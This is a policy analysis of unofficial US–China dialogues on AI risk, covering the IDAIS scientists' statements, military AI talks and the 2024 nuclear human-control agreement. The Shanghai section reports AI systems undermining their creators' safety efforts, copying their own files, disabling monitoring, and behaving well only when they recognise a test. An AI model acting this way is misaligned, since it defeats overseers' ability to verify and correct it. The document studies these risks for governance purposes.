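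On the second day the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, though the organisers had every reason to report it that way. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, which summarised a Financial Times report, took the officials' presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement. That reading is reasonable for the forum, since Beijing could easily have kept its officials away, but less convincing for the five red lines, which no official publicly adopted.

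Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, told Silicon UK that there had been "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. The choice of participants makes this less surprising. Guest and colleagues had advised organisers to invite people who were keen to improve AI safety, and Chinese members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue were noticeably more doubtful about advanced AI than their American colleagues. The IDAIS statements are good evidence that worried scientists in both countries worry about the same things, but they do not show how many other scientists share the worry.

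The Beijing meeting did not take place during a freeze, since the first official AI talks were only two months away.

### Venice, September 2024

The third meeting took place four months after the official talks in Geneva, while Washington and Beijing were still planning a second round. The Berggruen Institute, which also funded the Brookings–Tsinghua work, hosted the meeting at its house in Venice.

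The Venice signatories described AI safety as a "global public good", something that benefits every country, so that each is tempted to leave the others to provide it. The Ditchley signatories had used the same phrase eleven months earlier, although Gardels presented the Venice position as the first consensus of its kind among leading scientists from East and West. The new material in Venice was the detail on how governments could check what developers do.

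IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed that governments set early-warning thresholds below the Beijing red lines. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if people used it outside the conditions the safety case assumed.

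The signatories also asked national authorities to agree on incident reporting and contingency plans, and called for research into ways for states to verify each other's claims. The methods they listed included independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips.

Gardels printed a different version of the text, probably an earlier draft. In that version, funding for safety and verification research would eventually reach a third of all spending on AI research and development, in line with the Ditchley and Beijing statements. In the final text, the share is "a significant fraction". Gardels's version was weaker on safety cases, though, requiring only that a developer transparently demonstrate a low probability of harm. The participants seem to have bargained over the wording.

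About thirty people signed, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at the Singapore government's media and technology regulator. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, was the first employee of a leading American AI company to sign an IDAIS statement. On the second day the scientists presented the text to a group of policymakers. IDAIS named only Robinson from that group and did not give the policymakers' nationalities.

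### Shanghai, July 2025

By the next meeting, the official AI dialogue had been inactive for fourteen months, although the tariff truce had brought a period of calm. The meeting took place during the nine months when the Brookings–Tsinghua teams held no full round. Fu Ying again signed the statement.

IDAIS had gone more than ten months without a meeting. The trade fight may explain that gap, but the next one, after the truce, lasted almost nine months, so politics is probably not the whole explanation.

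The Shanghai statement is about AI systems that deceive the people who make them. The signatories wrote that some current systems show a "capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at safety and control, and gave examples. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) pointed out that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed the dangers in the future. This is correct for loss of control, though the Ditchley signatories had already described misuse by malicious people as a near-term risk. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, so this is a participant's assessment.

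The signatories asked for action from developers, governments and researchers. They said developers should evaluate the safety of advanced models before releasing them, including through tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave, and should keep monitoring the models afterwards. According to an article on the Chinese web portal NetEase, the signatories also called for outside assessments and a way to switch a system off at any time. These details are less certain because NetEase republishes material from many outlets.

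The scientists called on governments to agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checking. This recommendation addressed the weakness of the Beijing list. A government can promise that its systems will not seek power "unduly", but a rival government cannot check the promise. Concordia describes the new lines as "behavioral", meaning they concern what a system visibly does. For example, a tester can watch for a model that copies its own files to another computer or turns off its monitoring.

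Deception remains a problem even for lines of this kind. If a model can recognise a test, it can behave well during the test and differently afterwards, so a verified result proves little. This is why the signatories also asked for research into "safe-by-design" systems, whose developers would build in safety from the start instead of testing for it at the end.

About thirty people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Bowman. Wei Kai and Hu Naying came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI systems and helps write standards. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not listed as a signatory. Two of the laboratory's researchers did sign.

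Afterwards the scientists presented the text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, whom IDAIS did not name. Other meetings that week are better documented. On 24 July Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, met Hinton and other experts who had come for the World AI Conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Chen belongs to the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the party. Hinton later met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

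Concordia thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control in these conversations, because that was the main subject of his public speeches. The official readouts contain only general remarks about balancing development and safety. Chen received his guests as visitors to the conference, so the meeting does not count as an official response to the IDAIS statement.

### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London, turned to the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, especially by "non-state actors", which the signatories defined as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement in both languages.

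The subject was a shrewd choice for scientists who wanted two rival governments to listen. A government may suspect that limiting its own AI systems would help its rival, but neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a criminal group shuts down hospitals. The signatories said that the United States and China "in particular" had a special responsibility to coordinate. The 2023 and 2024 statements had named no country.

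The signatories predicted that within a year non-state actors with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states once had. They based this on AI systems that could already carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They wrote that some damage was now likely because governments had prepared too late.

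The signatories' main proposal on cyberattacks was for governments and developers to agree on thresholds of ability. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. The signatories wanted a legal agreement on this, not only voluntary promises. In the meantime, trusted defenders would get early access to the model so they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Developers would check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous abilities, and leading AI countries would share information about threats.

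The delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can switch off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied. Premier Li Qiang had promoted open-source development at the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to AFP's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development security* (2025). The Chinese signatories were thus endorsing possible delays to a kind of release that their own government encourages.

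The signatories expected the danger from AI in biology to arrive more slowly. They wrote that in two years leading AI systems had gone from well below doctoral-level experts to above them in answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory. In controlled studies, people using these systems did substantially better at writing protocols for work with viruses than people using only the internet. By mid-2025 the systems could also help non-experts with some steps of the laboratory work.

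The signatories proposed defences at different points on the way to an attack. Developers of open-weight models would remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, since safeguards added later are easy to strip out. The signatories conceded that this would slow the spread of dangerous knowledge but not stop it. Internationally coordinated rules would require companies that make custom DNA and RNA to screen what they produce, so that a would-be attacker who obtained a recipe from an AI system would still have trouble obtaining the material. Regulators would get early access to the riskiest models, under a tiered system like the safety levels for biological laboratories.

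In Beijing in 2024, the signatories had set a red line against AI systems able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by themselves. In the London statement two years later, they reported that leading systems could already perform complex attacks. Whether any system had crossed the line depends on how much human help it needed, but the line was clearly close. At Ditchley the scientists had wanted governments to shut down a system that crossed a red line. In London they asked instead for tests, delays and identity checks, and their statement does not use the term "red line".

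Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four founders among the signatories and mentions no meeting with officials. A month later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a new official AI dialogue, but the timing alone does not show that the two events are connected.

### Who did not sign

The signatory lists of the first four meetings include nobody with a US government title. They include people in public posts elsewhere, such as Ong Chen Hui of the Singapore regulator and, at Ditchley, Karine Perset of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In their accounts, the organisers mention meetings with Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai but name no American official at any of the five dialogues. American participants may have briefed Washington privately, but they left no public record comparable with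 the Chinese one.

Most leading American AI companies are missing too. Bowman signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, signed in Shanghai while advising xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta appears on the first four lists. Chinese companies were better represented, with signatories from Zhipu, ByteDance, the safety company RealAI and the start-up StepFun, but none from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

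These gaps matter because developers would have to carry out most of the measures proposed in the statements. A researcher who signs in a personal capacity does not commit their company, but can argue for the text internally. Most of the companies that build the strongest American models have no signatory who could do that.

### Did the red lines reach policy?

A statement has a documented effect on policy if a government or company cites it, or if an official credits it. Nearly all of the evidence that IDAIS affected policy is weaker, consisting of later documents that contain the same ideas as its statements. Both may have drawn on a third source, since warnings about human control of AI were common well before IDAIS existed.

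The best candidate for real influence by the dialogues is a framework for managing severe AI risks that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception, among other dangers. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against them. The framework closely resembles the Beijing and Venice statements, and researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice one. But Concordia traces the framework to Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law", a principle that safety should advance as fast as capability. Zhou had presented it with yellow and red lines in July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement and two months before the Venice one. He may have taken the idea of red lines from the Beijing statement, but Concordia does not claim that he did.

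The case that the dialogues influenced Chinese industry is weaker. Days after the Shanghai meeting, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology released revised safety commitments that 22 Chinese companies had signed. Wei and Hu, who had just signed the IDAIS statement, both worked at the academy. The companies promised to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk settings and to join international dialogues on safety. But the revision contains no red lines and does not define the dangers it covers. The first version dated from December 2024, and the academy had almost certainly drafted most of the revision before the scientists met.

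Some Chinese official language also resembles the IDAIS statements. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of ensuring that humanity can press "the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from an American group that warns of human extinction from AI. The Ditchley signatories had asked for rapid shutdown procedures in 2023. Also in July 2026, WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) warned that advanced AI could threaten critical infrastructure, three months after the London signatories gave the same warning. Neither passage credits the scientists, and by 2026 governments had many other reasons to worry about AI and cyberattacks.

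The dialogues have had a clearer route into policy through individual participants than through their texts. On 2 November 2023, two weeks after Ditchley, the British government announced that it had commissioned Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI risk, according to its *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Ditchley was probably not the reason he was chosen, since he was already one of the most cited scientists in the field, but he began the work having just spent three days discussing the subject with Chinese colleagues.

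Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argue that Chinese participation in international forums and publications helped establish AI safety as a possible policy priority in China, though one that ranks below economic growth. They cite the Bletchley summit and a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised. IDAIS brought together some of the same people and may have had a similar effect, as one influence among several.

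The dialogues have had less visible influence in Washington. In the same week the scientists in Shanghai asked for mandatory safety evaluations, Trump announced an AI strategy that included a promise to "remove red tape and onerous regulation".

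## Unofficial military talks: the 2022 cutoff and the 2024 nuclear statement

It is hard to trace any government policy to a particular meeting of the International Dialogues. Two American participants make more direct claims about military matters. Sarah Beran, the former White House official, told NPR in September 2026 that the Biden administration had used Track II meetings to prepare for the return of military contact after the August 2022 cutoff. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that only "years of quiet dialogue" at the Track II level had made this agreement possible.

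Beran's claim is more credible than Shanahan's because she worked on the official side and says only that unofficial meetings helped. Shanahan had left government by 2020 and could not see how officials reached their agreement.

### How military contact came back

Beran, who was later deputy chief of mission at the embassy in Beijing, according to The Wire China, told NPR that officials first "floated some ideas" in Track II dialogues about what renewed military contact could look like, including how senior the participants should be and what they would discuss. The officials then returned to formal channels to negotiate.

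Practitioners call this a trial balloon. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a study by the charity Founders Pledge, which funds several US–China dialogues, explains how it works. Officials in one country ask an unofficial participant to raise an idea and watch how the other delegation reacts. If the delegation reacts badly, neither government has made a proposal or has to refuse one. If it reacts well, diplomats can raise the idea themselves with less risk of embarrassment.

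Washington had good reason to want this protection in 2023, because its open requests were failing. Antony Blinken finally reached Beijing that June and pressed for military contact in his meetings, including 35 minutes with Xi, but left without it. The Pentagon still hoped for direct talks between the defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Li Shangfu, but its spokeswoman said the Chinese had "chosen not to walk through that door", The Washington Times (2023) reported.

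The two governments still discussed the subject in person. In July 2023 Ambassador Xie Feng met Ely Ratner at the Pentagon, where Ratner was the senior official for Asia. Ratner asked for open lines between the militaries, and Xie asked the United States to "remove obstacles" and handle Taiwan cautiously, according to The Washington Times. China had not cut every military contact either. When Austin met Li's successor, Dong Jun, in Singapore on 31 May 2024, AFP described it as the ministers' first substantive face-to-face meeting in 18 months (Teng and Abbugao, 2024). The previous one was therefore in about November 2022, three months into the cutoff.

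Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside on 15 November 2023 to resume the cancelled talks, and contact returned in stages over the next year. General Charles Q. Brown Jr., chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his Chinese counterpart by video in late December. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said the call had "yielded positive and constructive outcomes", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*. Military officials then held their first in-person talks since 2020. The ministers' meeting in Singapore lasted 75 minutes. Yun Sun (2024) of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thought the press had overlooked the meeting's importance.

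The eighteenth round of the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, one of the three channels Beijing had cancelled, took place in Beijing on 14 and 15 September 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). By the Lima summit that November, the White House also counted engagements between theater commanders among the channels both leaders wanted to keep.

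### Who else met, and what kept people apart

Pandemic rules account for some of the missing meetings. China quarantined arriving travellers until 8 January 2023, so for the first five months of the cutoff an American expert could hardly attend a short meeting there. Travel restrictions had also disrupted meetings long before Pelosi went to Taiwan. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) reported that they had forced the third round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue online in October 2020. Military officials had not met in person since 2020 either, two years before the cutoff.

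But Beijing stopped the official talks of 2022 by announcement. Travel rules were not the cause, because officers can talk by video, as Brown later did. Beijing's interest in the talks had been weak for some time. In August 2021, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) observed that Chinese leaders kept calling for general dialogue but appeared less enthusiastic about military relations, while Austin and other American officials were asking for better crisis communications.

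After January 2023 the remaining obstacles were partly political. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy reported on an unofficial US–China discussion that June (NCAFP, 2023). Participants wanted more direct flights, easier visas, a shorter blacklist of scholars, restored Fulbright exchanges and reopened consulates. The pandemic had cut the flights, but governments had drawn up the blacklists and closed the consulates.

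Organisers could replace some lost meetings with video calls, though not very well. Nearly everyone Founders Pledge interviewed stressed the importance of meeting in person, and some said the real progress happened "at the bar". Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely afterwards. Video calls lack that informal time, and they are easier to intercept.

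Several unofficial security dialogues were nonetheless active during the cutoff. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams met in Milan in September 2023. The talks on testing military AI that later moved to Thailand began around the start of that year. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations may also have held its annual security dialogue in 2022 and 2023. *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue* counts the October 2025 round in Guizhou as the fifteenth, which is consistent with a series that never missed a year but does not prove that a round took place in either 2022 or 2023.

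The most important missing dialogue, on nuclear weapons, had ended before the pandemic. It lost its Pentagon funding in 2019, after about 15 years, without leading to official nuclear talks, according to *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a review for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Private money later filled part of the gap. In September 2023 Founders Pledge advised a $200,000 grant to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, for US–China nuclear dialogues. Chinese delegates to those talks offered reassurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan.

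### Would contact have returned anyway?

Several things support Beran's account. She was describing her own office's work, and she was specific about what officials wanted to test. Her claim is also modest, since she says the formal channels did the negotiating.

Beran's account also has gaps. She did not tell NPR which dialogues carried the ideas, when, or how the Chinese participants responded. She appears to be the only official who has described this sequence in public. When she spoke, she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues, so she had an interest in showing that they work. The White House did not mention unofficial talks when it announced the Woodside agreement, but governments do not normally publicize back channels.

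John Kirby, then the National Security Council's spokesman, said the renewed contact was "all a result of the discussion" between Biden and Xi, according to NTD's *US, Chinese Military Officials Hold 1st In-Person Talks Since 2020*. A spokesman has reason to credit his president. Kirby's explanation is also compatible with Beran's, because officials normally settle the details of a summit agreement before the leaders meet.

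China's dismissal of Defense Minister Li Shangfu in October 2023, three weeks before Woodside, probably helped too. Li had been under American sanctions since 2018 over arms purchases from Russia, and Beijing objected to holding ministerial talks while he was sanctioned. His departure removed one obstacle to a ministers' meeting, but it does not explain the return of talks between lower-ranking officers.

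Contact would probably have resumed without the Track II meetings. Both militaries had used the cancelled channels for years, Washington was openly asking to restore them, and the decision was Xi's. Unofficial participants may still have saved time by finding out which ranks and topics Beijing would accept, which is roughly what Beran says they did.

### The Thailand series on military AI

The dialogue Shanahan joined is harder to identify, because its participants kept the organisers' names out of the press. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* is based on interviews with Shanahan and an anonymous former senior American official. The meeting took place in May 2024, around the time of the first official AI talks in Geneva.

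Two documents from other organisations show that the convenor was INHR, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva. Founders Pledge quotes the anonymous official as a participant in talks it had funded, and it lists a €115,000 grant for them to INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) in Beijing. INHR's founder, Eric Richardson, is a former American diplomat whose postings included China, according to University College Cork. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) records that a working group of its dialogue met in Thailand in May 2024. INHR runs that dialogue with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

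INHR calls the dialogue trilateral because it has American, Chinese and international delegations. Members of the international delegation have come from Russia, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several other European countries. Participants include retired generals, diplomats, technical specialists and people from private companies.

The group added AI to its agenda in about 2018, when one expert proposed it. By around 2020 it was working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The code may be the draft that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, produced after two years of consultation with American, Chinese and other experts. The Centre's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* describes the purpose of those consultations in nearly the same words that CNAS later used for the INHR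 talks, although neither organisation mentions the other.

The anonymous official said the Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles, and the Americans used invented incidents to show why principles were not enough. In one, a weapon from "Green-Land" hits an aircraft from "Blue-Land" and kills the pilot. Green-Land says the algorithm malfunctioned and nobody intended the attack. The players quickly saw that no government would believe this in a tense moment. A country can hope to be believed only if it can show how it tested the weapon before the accident.

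That led the group to testing standards and to the question of who investigates afterwards. Neither China nor the United States would let the other's officials investigate its military, so the group looked for common rules on investigation that would let each country trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it.

The conversations were sometimes uncomfortable. The official remembered a Chinese participant proposing a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected to the remaining risk, asking, perhaps as a joke, whether that meant one dead American.

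In Thailand, the American delegation wanted to finish the testing standards and start discussing the use of generative AI to make chemical and biological weapons. Before the trip, its members met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices and planned to report back afterwards. The dialogue therefore had a working connection to the American government while the nuclear statement was being negotiated.

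The testing standards appeared in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion, as CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Its 22 recommended practices include testing AI systems in conditions close to real use, continuing to test them after deployment, and considering common standards for investigating serious incidents. The closest it comes to nuclear weapons is a recommendation that test plans identify catastrophic errors, "especially in the case of strategic command and control systems", and none of the practices covers who decides to launch.

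### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before.

The sentence covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information on which a leader would base it. *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a scenario in which a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI wrongly reports an American surprise attack. If Chinese leaders believed the warning and ordered a strike, humans would have controlled the decision, but the war would still have started by mistake.

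Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the long-term risk was two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would uphold the statement. The governments returned to the subject in November 2026, with an understanding on the role of humans in military decisions.

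### Where the nuclear statement came from

The United States had already adopted the principle in the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Colin Kahl, who later led the Brookings team, was a senior Pentagon official at the time, so on the American side the idea may have passed from government to Track II as much as the other way. Even earlier, in March 2021, a national commission on AI had urged the Pentagon to talk to the Chinese military about how AI might affect stability in a crisis.

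Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense that by November 2023 the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). Just before the Woodside summit, the *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge. In Lima a year later, Sullivan said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

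Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that the statement took "more than a year of negotiation". If that is exact, talks began before Woodside. He said it took that long because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

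Much of the negotiation seems to have taken place outside the best-known official meetings. Wang writes in *Can US and China overcome mutual mistrust* that Austin and Dong did not discuss military AI in Singapore. VOV reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024 are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions either. The most likely setting is therefore the White House's own contacts with Chinese diplomats.

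### Whose idea was it?

More than one group has linked its work to the 2024 nuclear statement. Kahl said at a Brookings webinar in January 2025 that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had identified human control of nuclear launches as an area of agreement, and that they were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds that dialogue, went further, crediting the progress to the dialogue's glossary of AI terms. But the glossary came out in August 2024, when official negotiations had been under way for most of a year, which counts against his claim.

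Kahl's more careful version is easier to accept. The Brookings–Tsinghua experts had agreed on the principle by spring 2024, and they have a stronger record on what Shanahan called "this very topic" than the INHR dialogue, whose published work from those years is about testing. Shanahan credited Track II in general, so his claim does not depend on the INHR talks alone.

The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a body close to the foreign ministry, held the second meeting of another unofficial AI dialogue by video on 7 August 2024. According to CPIFA (2024), Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, led the Americans, and the Chinese team included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. At least three groups were in contact with officials between Woodside and Lima. Any of them might have helped, and it would be difficult to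 isolate the effect of one.

Sullivan has not confirmed any of these claims. He did not mention Track II when he explained the agreement to reporters in Lima. In his 2026 essay he discussed both the nuclear statement and unofficial talks, which he called valuable and said should continue, but he did not connect the two. The talks may still have played a part, since a former official may leave out others' contributions or not know what Chinese experts were telling their own government.

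Founders Pledge warns that self-promotion makes claims of this kind hard to evaluate, and its favourite historical case has better evidence. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet negotiators were stuck on how to tell secret nuclear tests from earthquakes, because Moscow rejected inspectors on its territory. Scientists at the Pugwash Conferences proposed sealed "black box" detectors instead. President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission both credited Pugwash with the breakthrough. The final treaty did not use the boxes, but the proposal had helped get the talks moving. Historians can name the idea, the meeting where it arose and the officials who took it up. The evidence that unofficial talks helped restore military contact is limited to one official and a general description of the ideas. The nuclear statement rests on a well-known principle, and so far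 no official has said it came from Track II.

The 15 years of Pentagon-funded nuclear talks also weaken Shanahan's argument. They lasted longer than the AI dialogues and included more serving officials, yet they never produced an official nuclear dialogue. Years of discussion cannot have been enough on their own, so something else had to change before Lima.

The anonymous participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of the Woodside summit without Track II, because officials needed to become comfortable with a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. Track II may be how some officials learned about AI. But Glaser had said before the summit that China was signalling interest in rules for AI, and China had signed the Bletchley declaration two weeks earlier, so the subject could have reached the agenda in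 other ways.

The best remaining case for unofficial influence is that the talks helped change Beijing's position. China had declined to sign a text on military AI at a conference in Seoul in September 2024, and when a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed since then, he told the reporter to ask the Chinese. But the Seoul text covered much besides nuclear weapons, so Beijing may have objected to something else in it. Xi may also have wanted a successful last meeting with Biden, and the nuclear statement was easy to accept because it required no inspections or changes to weapons.

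Chinese experts who had spent years discussing these questions with Americans could still have made the agreement easier by assuring their officials that the proposal was not a trap. Founders Pledge argues that Track II can work surprisingly well in centralised states, and cites the historian Matthew Evangelista on the Soviet Union, where a few well-placed advocates could win over the general secretary despite resistance from the military. No Chinese official has said publicly that this happened before Lima. Without the unofficial talks, Washington would almost certainly have made the same proposal, but Beijing might have taken longer to accept it or turned it down again.

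## University and think-tank exchanges during the 2025 trade war

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams and the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) each had a gap in their meetings in the spring of 2025, when the tariff fight was at its worst. Some of the many smaller groups that bring Americans and Chinese together may have met in those weeks.

A dialogue between two delegations is a channel because each side can question the other in private and expect an answer, either immediately or at the next meeting. A joint paper shows that its authors agreed on a text, which they could have done by email, and speakers on a conference panel take turns addressing an audience. Papers and panels can lead to dialogues, and scientists sometimes meet privately alongside a public conference, as they did for IDAIS in Shanghai in July 2025. But counting papers, panels and dialogues all as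 "exchanges" makes contact look steadier than it was.

| State of the trade fight | Date | Exchange | Form | AI on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs rising | 11 March 2025 | Paper by Oxford, Carnegie, Concordia AI and others | Joint paper | Yes |
| Tariffs at their peak | April 2025 | AI safety research, Singapore | Conference | Yes |
| | 25 April 2025 | Shanghai Forum session | Conference panel | Yes |
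| Tariff cut in force, Busan truce not yet agreed | 20–25 July 2025 | Economists, New York | Dialogue | In finance only |
| | 15 October 2025 | Carnegie and Tsinghua | Dialogue | No |
| | 23 October 2025 | Georgetown and the University of Hong Kong, online | Dialogue | Not mentioned |
| | 28–31 October 2025 | Digital economy, Beijing | Dialogue | Yes |
| After the Busan truce | 16–19 November 2025 | People's Dialogue, Los Angeles | Dialogue | One of four themes |
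| | 5 December 2025 | AI and nuclear energy, Vienna | Dialogue | Yes |
| | 10–11 December 2025 | Harvard, Peking University and Singapore | Conference | Yes |
| | 16–17 December 2025 | Strategic security, Beijing | Dialogue | With nuclear weapons |
| | 10 March 2026 | Fudan University, Shanghai | Workshop | Yes |
| | 25 August 2026 | Asia Society, Beijing | Track 1.5 dialogue | One of several areas |

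Experts from many countries were still meeting at the height of the trade war. In April 2025 the Singapore government hosted a conference whose final text, on priorities for AI safety research, had 88 signatories from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers, according to Yaqi Li's essay for China Focus. *Building Sustainable Global AI Governance Frameworks* (2025), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, reports that academics, diplomats and technologists discussed AI governance at the Shanghai Forum on 25 April, the day after China's commerce ministry denied that any trade negotiations were under way. Neither event held separate talks between an American and a Chinese delegation.

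Li argues that cooperation on AI governance research "intensified" during Trump's second term while cooperation on policy broke down. For the spring of 2025, "continued" would be a safer word, because several of Li's examples are papers or large conferences, and one, a research network launched in February 2025, is a Chinese domestic body. Private dialogues may have taken place in those weeks without being announced, but no dialogue with a published date did.

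### The digital economy dialogue in 2024 and 2025

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations started its Track II dialogue on the digital economy in 2019. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, leads the American side. Xu Lin, who chairs the China-U.S. Green Fund and used to work at China's state planning agency, leads the Chinese side. The group writes an agreed text at the end of each round, and the National Committee and the fund send it to agencies in both governments.

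This dialogue did meet during the worst part of the 2022–2023 freeze. Its fifth round took place on Zoom in two sessions, on 19 December 2022 and 13 February 2023. The second session came less than two weeks after Antony Blinken postponed his trip to Beijing over the balloon. The round covered data, business software and semiconductors, so it is evidence that technology experts kept talking, though not about AI.

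The trade war tested the dialogue less. It has met about once a year since 2020, usually between October and December, so the organisers had no round to cancel in spring 2025. The seventh round was in Washington on 7 and 8 October 2024. The eighth opened in Beijing on 28 October 2025, while it was still unclear whether Trump and Xi would reach a truce, and they reached one before it closed.

Both texts list the delegates. Eleven Americans and ten Chinese took part in 2024. In 2025 there were eight Americans and at least sixteen Chinese, although the National Committee describes the delegations as evenly divided. Seven of the eight Americans were returning. They included investors, an insurance executive, a technology policy consultant and a Stanford researcher, but nobody from a laboratory that builds leading AI models. The Chinese added people who work on AI governance, among them Xiao Qian,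 who helps run the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and Liang Zheng, who directs a Tsinghua research centre on the subject. The 2024 Chinese delegation included a serving official, the director of the foreign exchange office at Beijing's municipal bureau of economy and information technology, which brings that year's round close to Track 1.5 by the usual definitions.

The recommendations are joint, so the texts seldom show what one delegation wanted and the other resisted. Most address both governments. The main exception on AI came in 2024, when the delegates asked China to consider founding an AI safety institute and the United States to support its entry into the international network of such institutes, which grew out of the Bletchley summit.

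| Subject | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official AI talks | Continue the current ones and add topics such as watermarking | Start bilateral talks on AI safety and security, with some urgency |
| Testing models | Leading companies should work with the network of AI safety institutes | Each country's tests should produce results the other can use |
| International bodies | Support the OECD and Bletchley processes | Support the summits, promote red lines at the United Nations and elsewhere, and invite Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks |
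| Loss of control | Not mentioned | A high-level dialogue of leading laboratories and safety experts |
| Cyberattacks | Neither country should plant malware in the other's critical digital infrastructure | Neither should attack the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure |

The first row reflects the lapse of the official dialogue. In October 2024, five months after the Geneva meeting, the National Committee and its partners asked the governments to "continue the current" talks, but a year later they asked the governments to begin talks.

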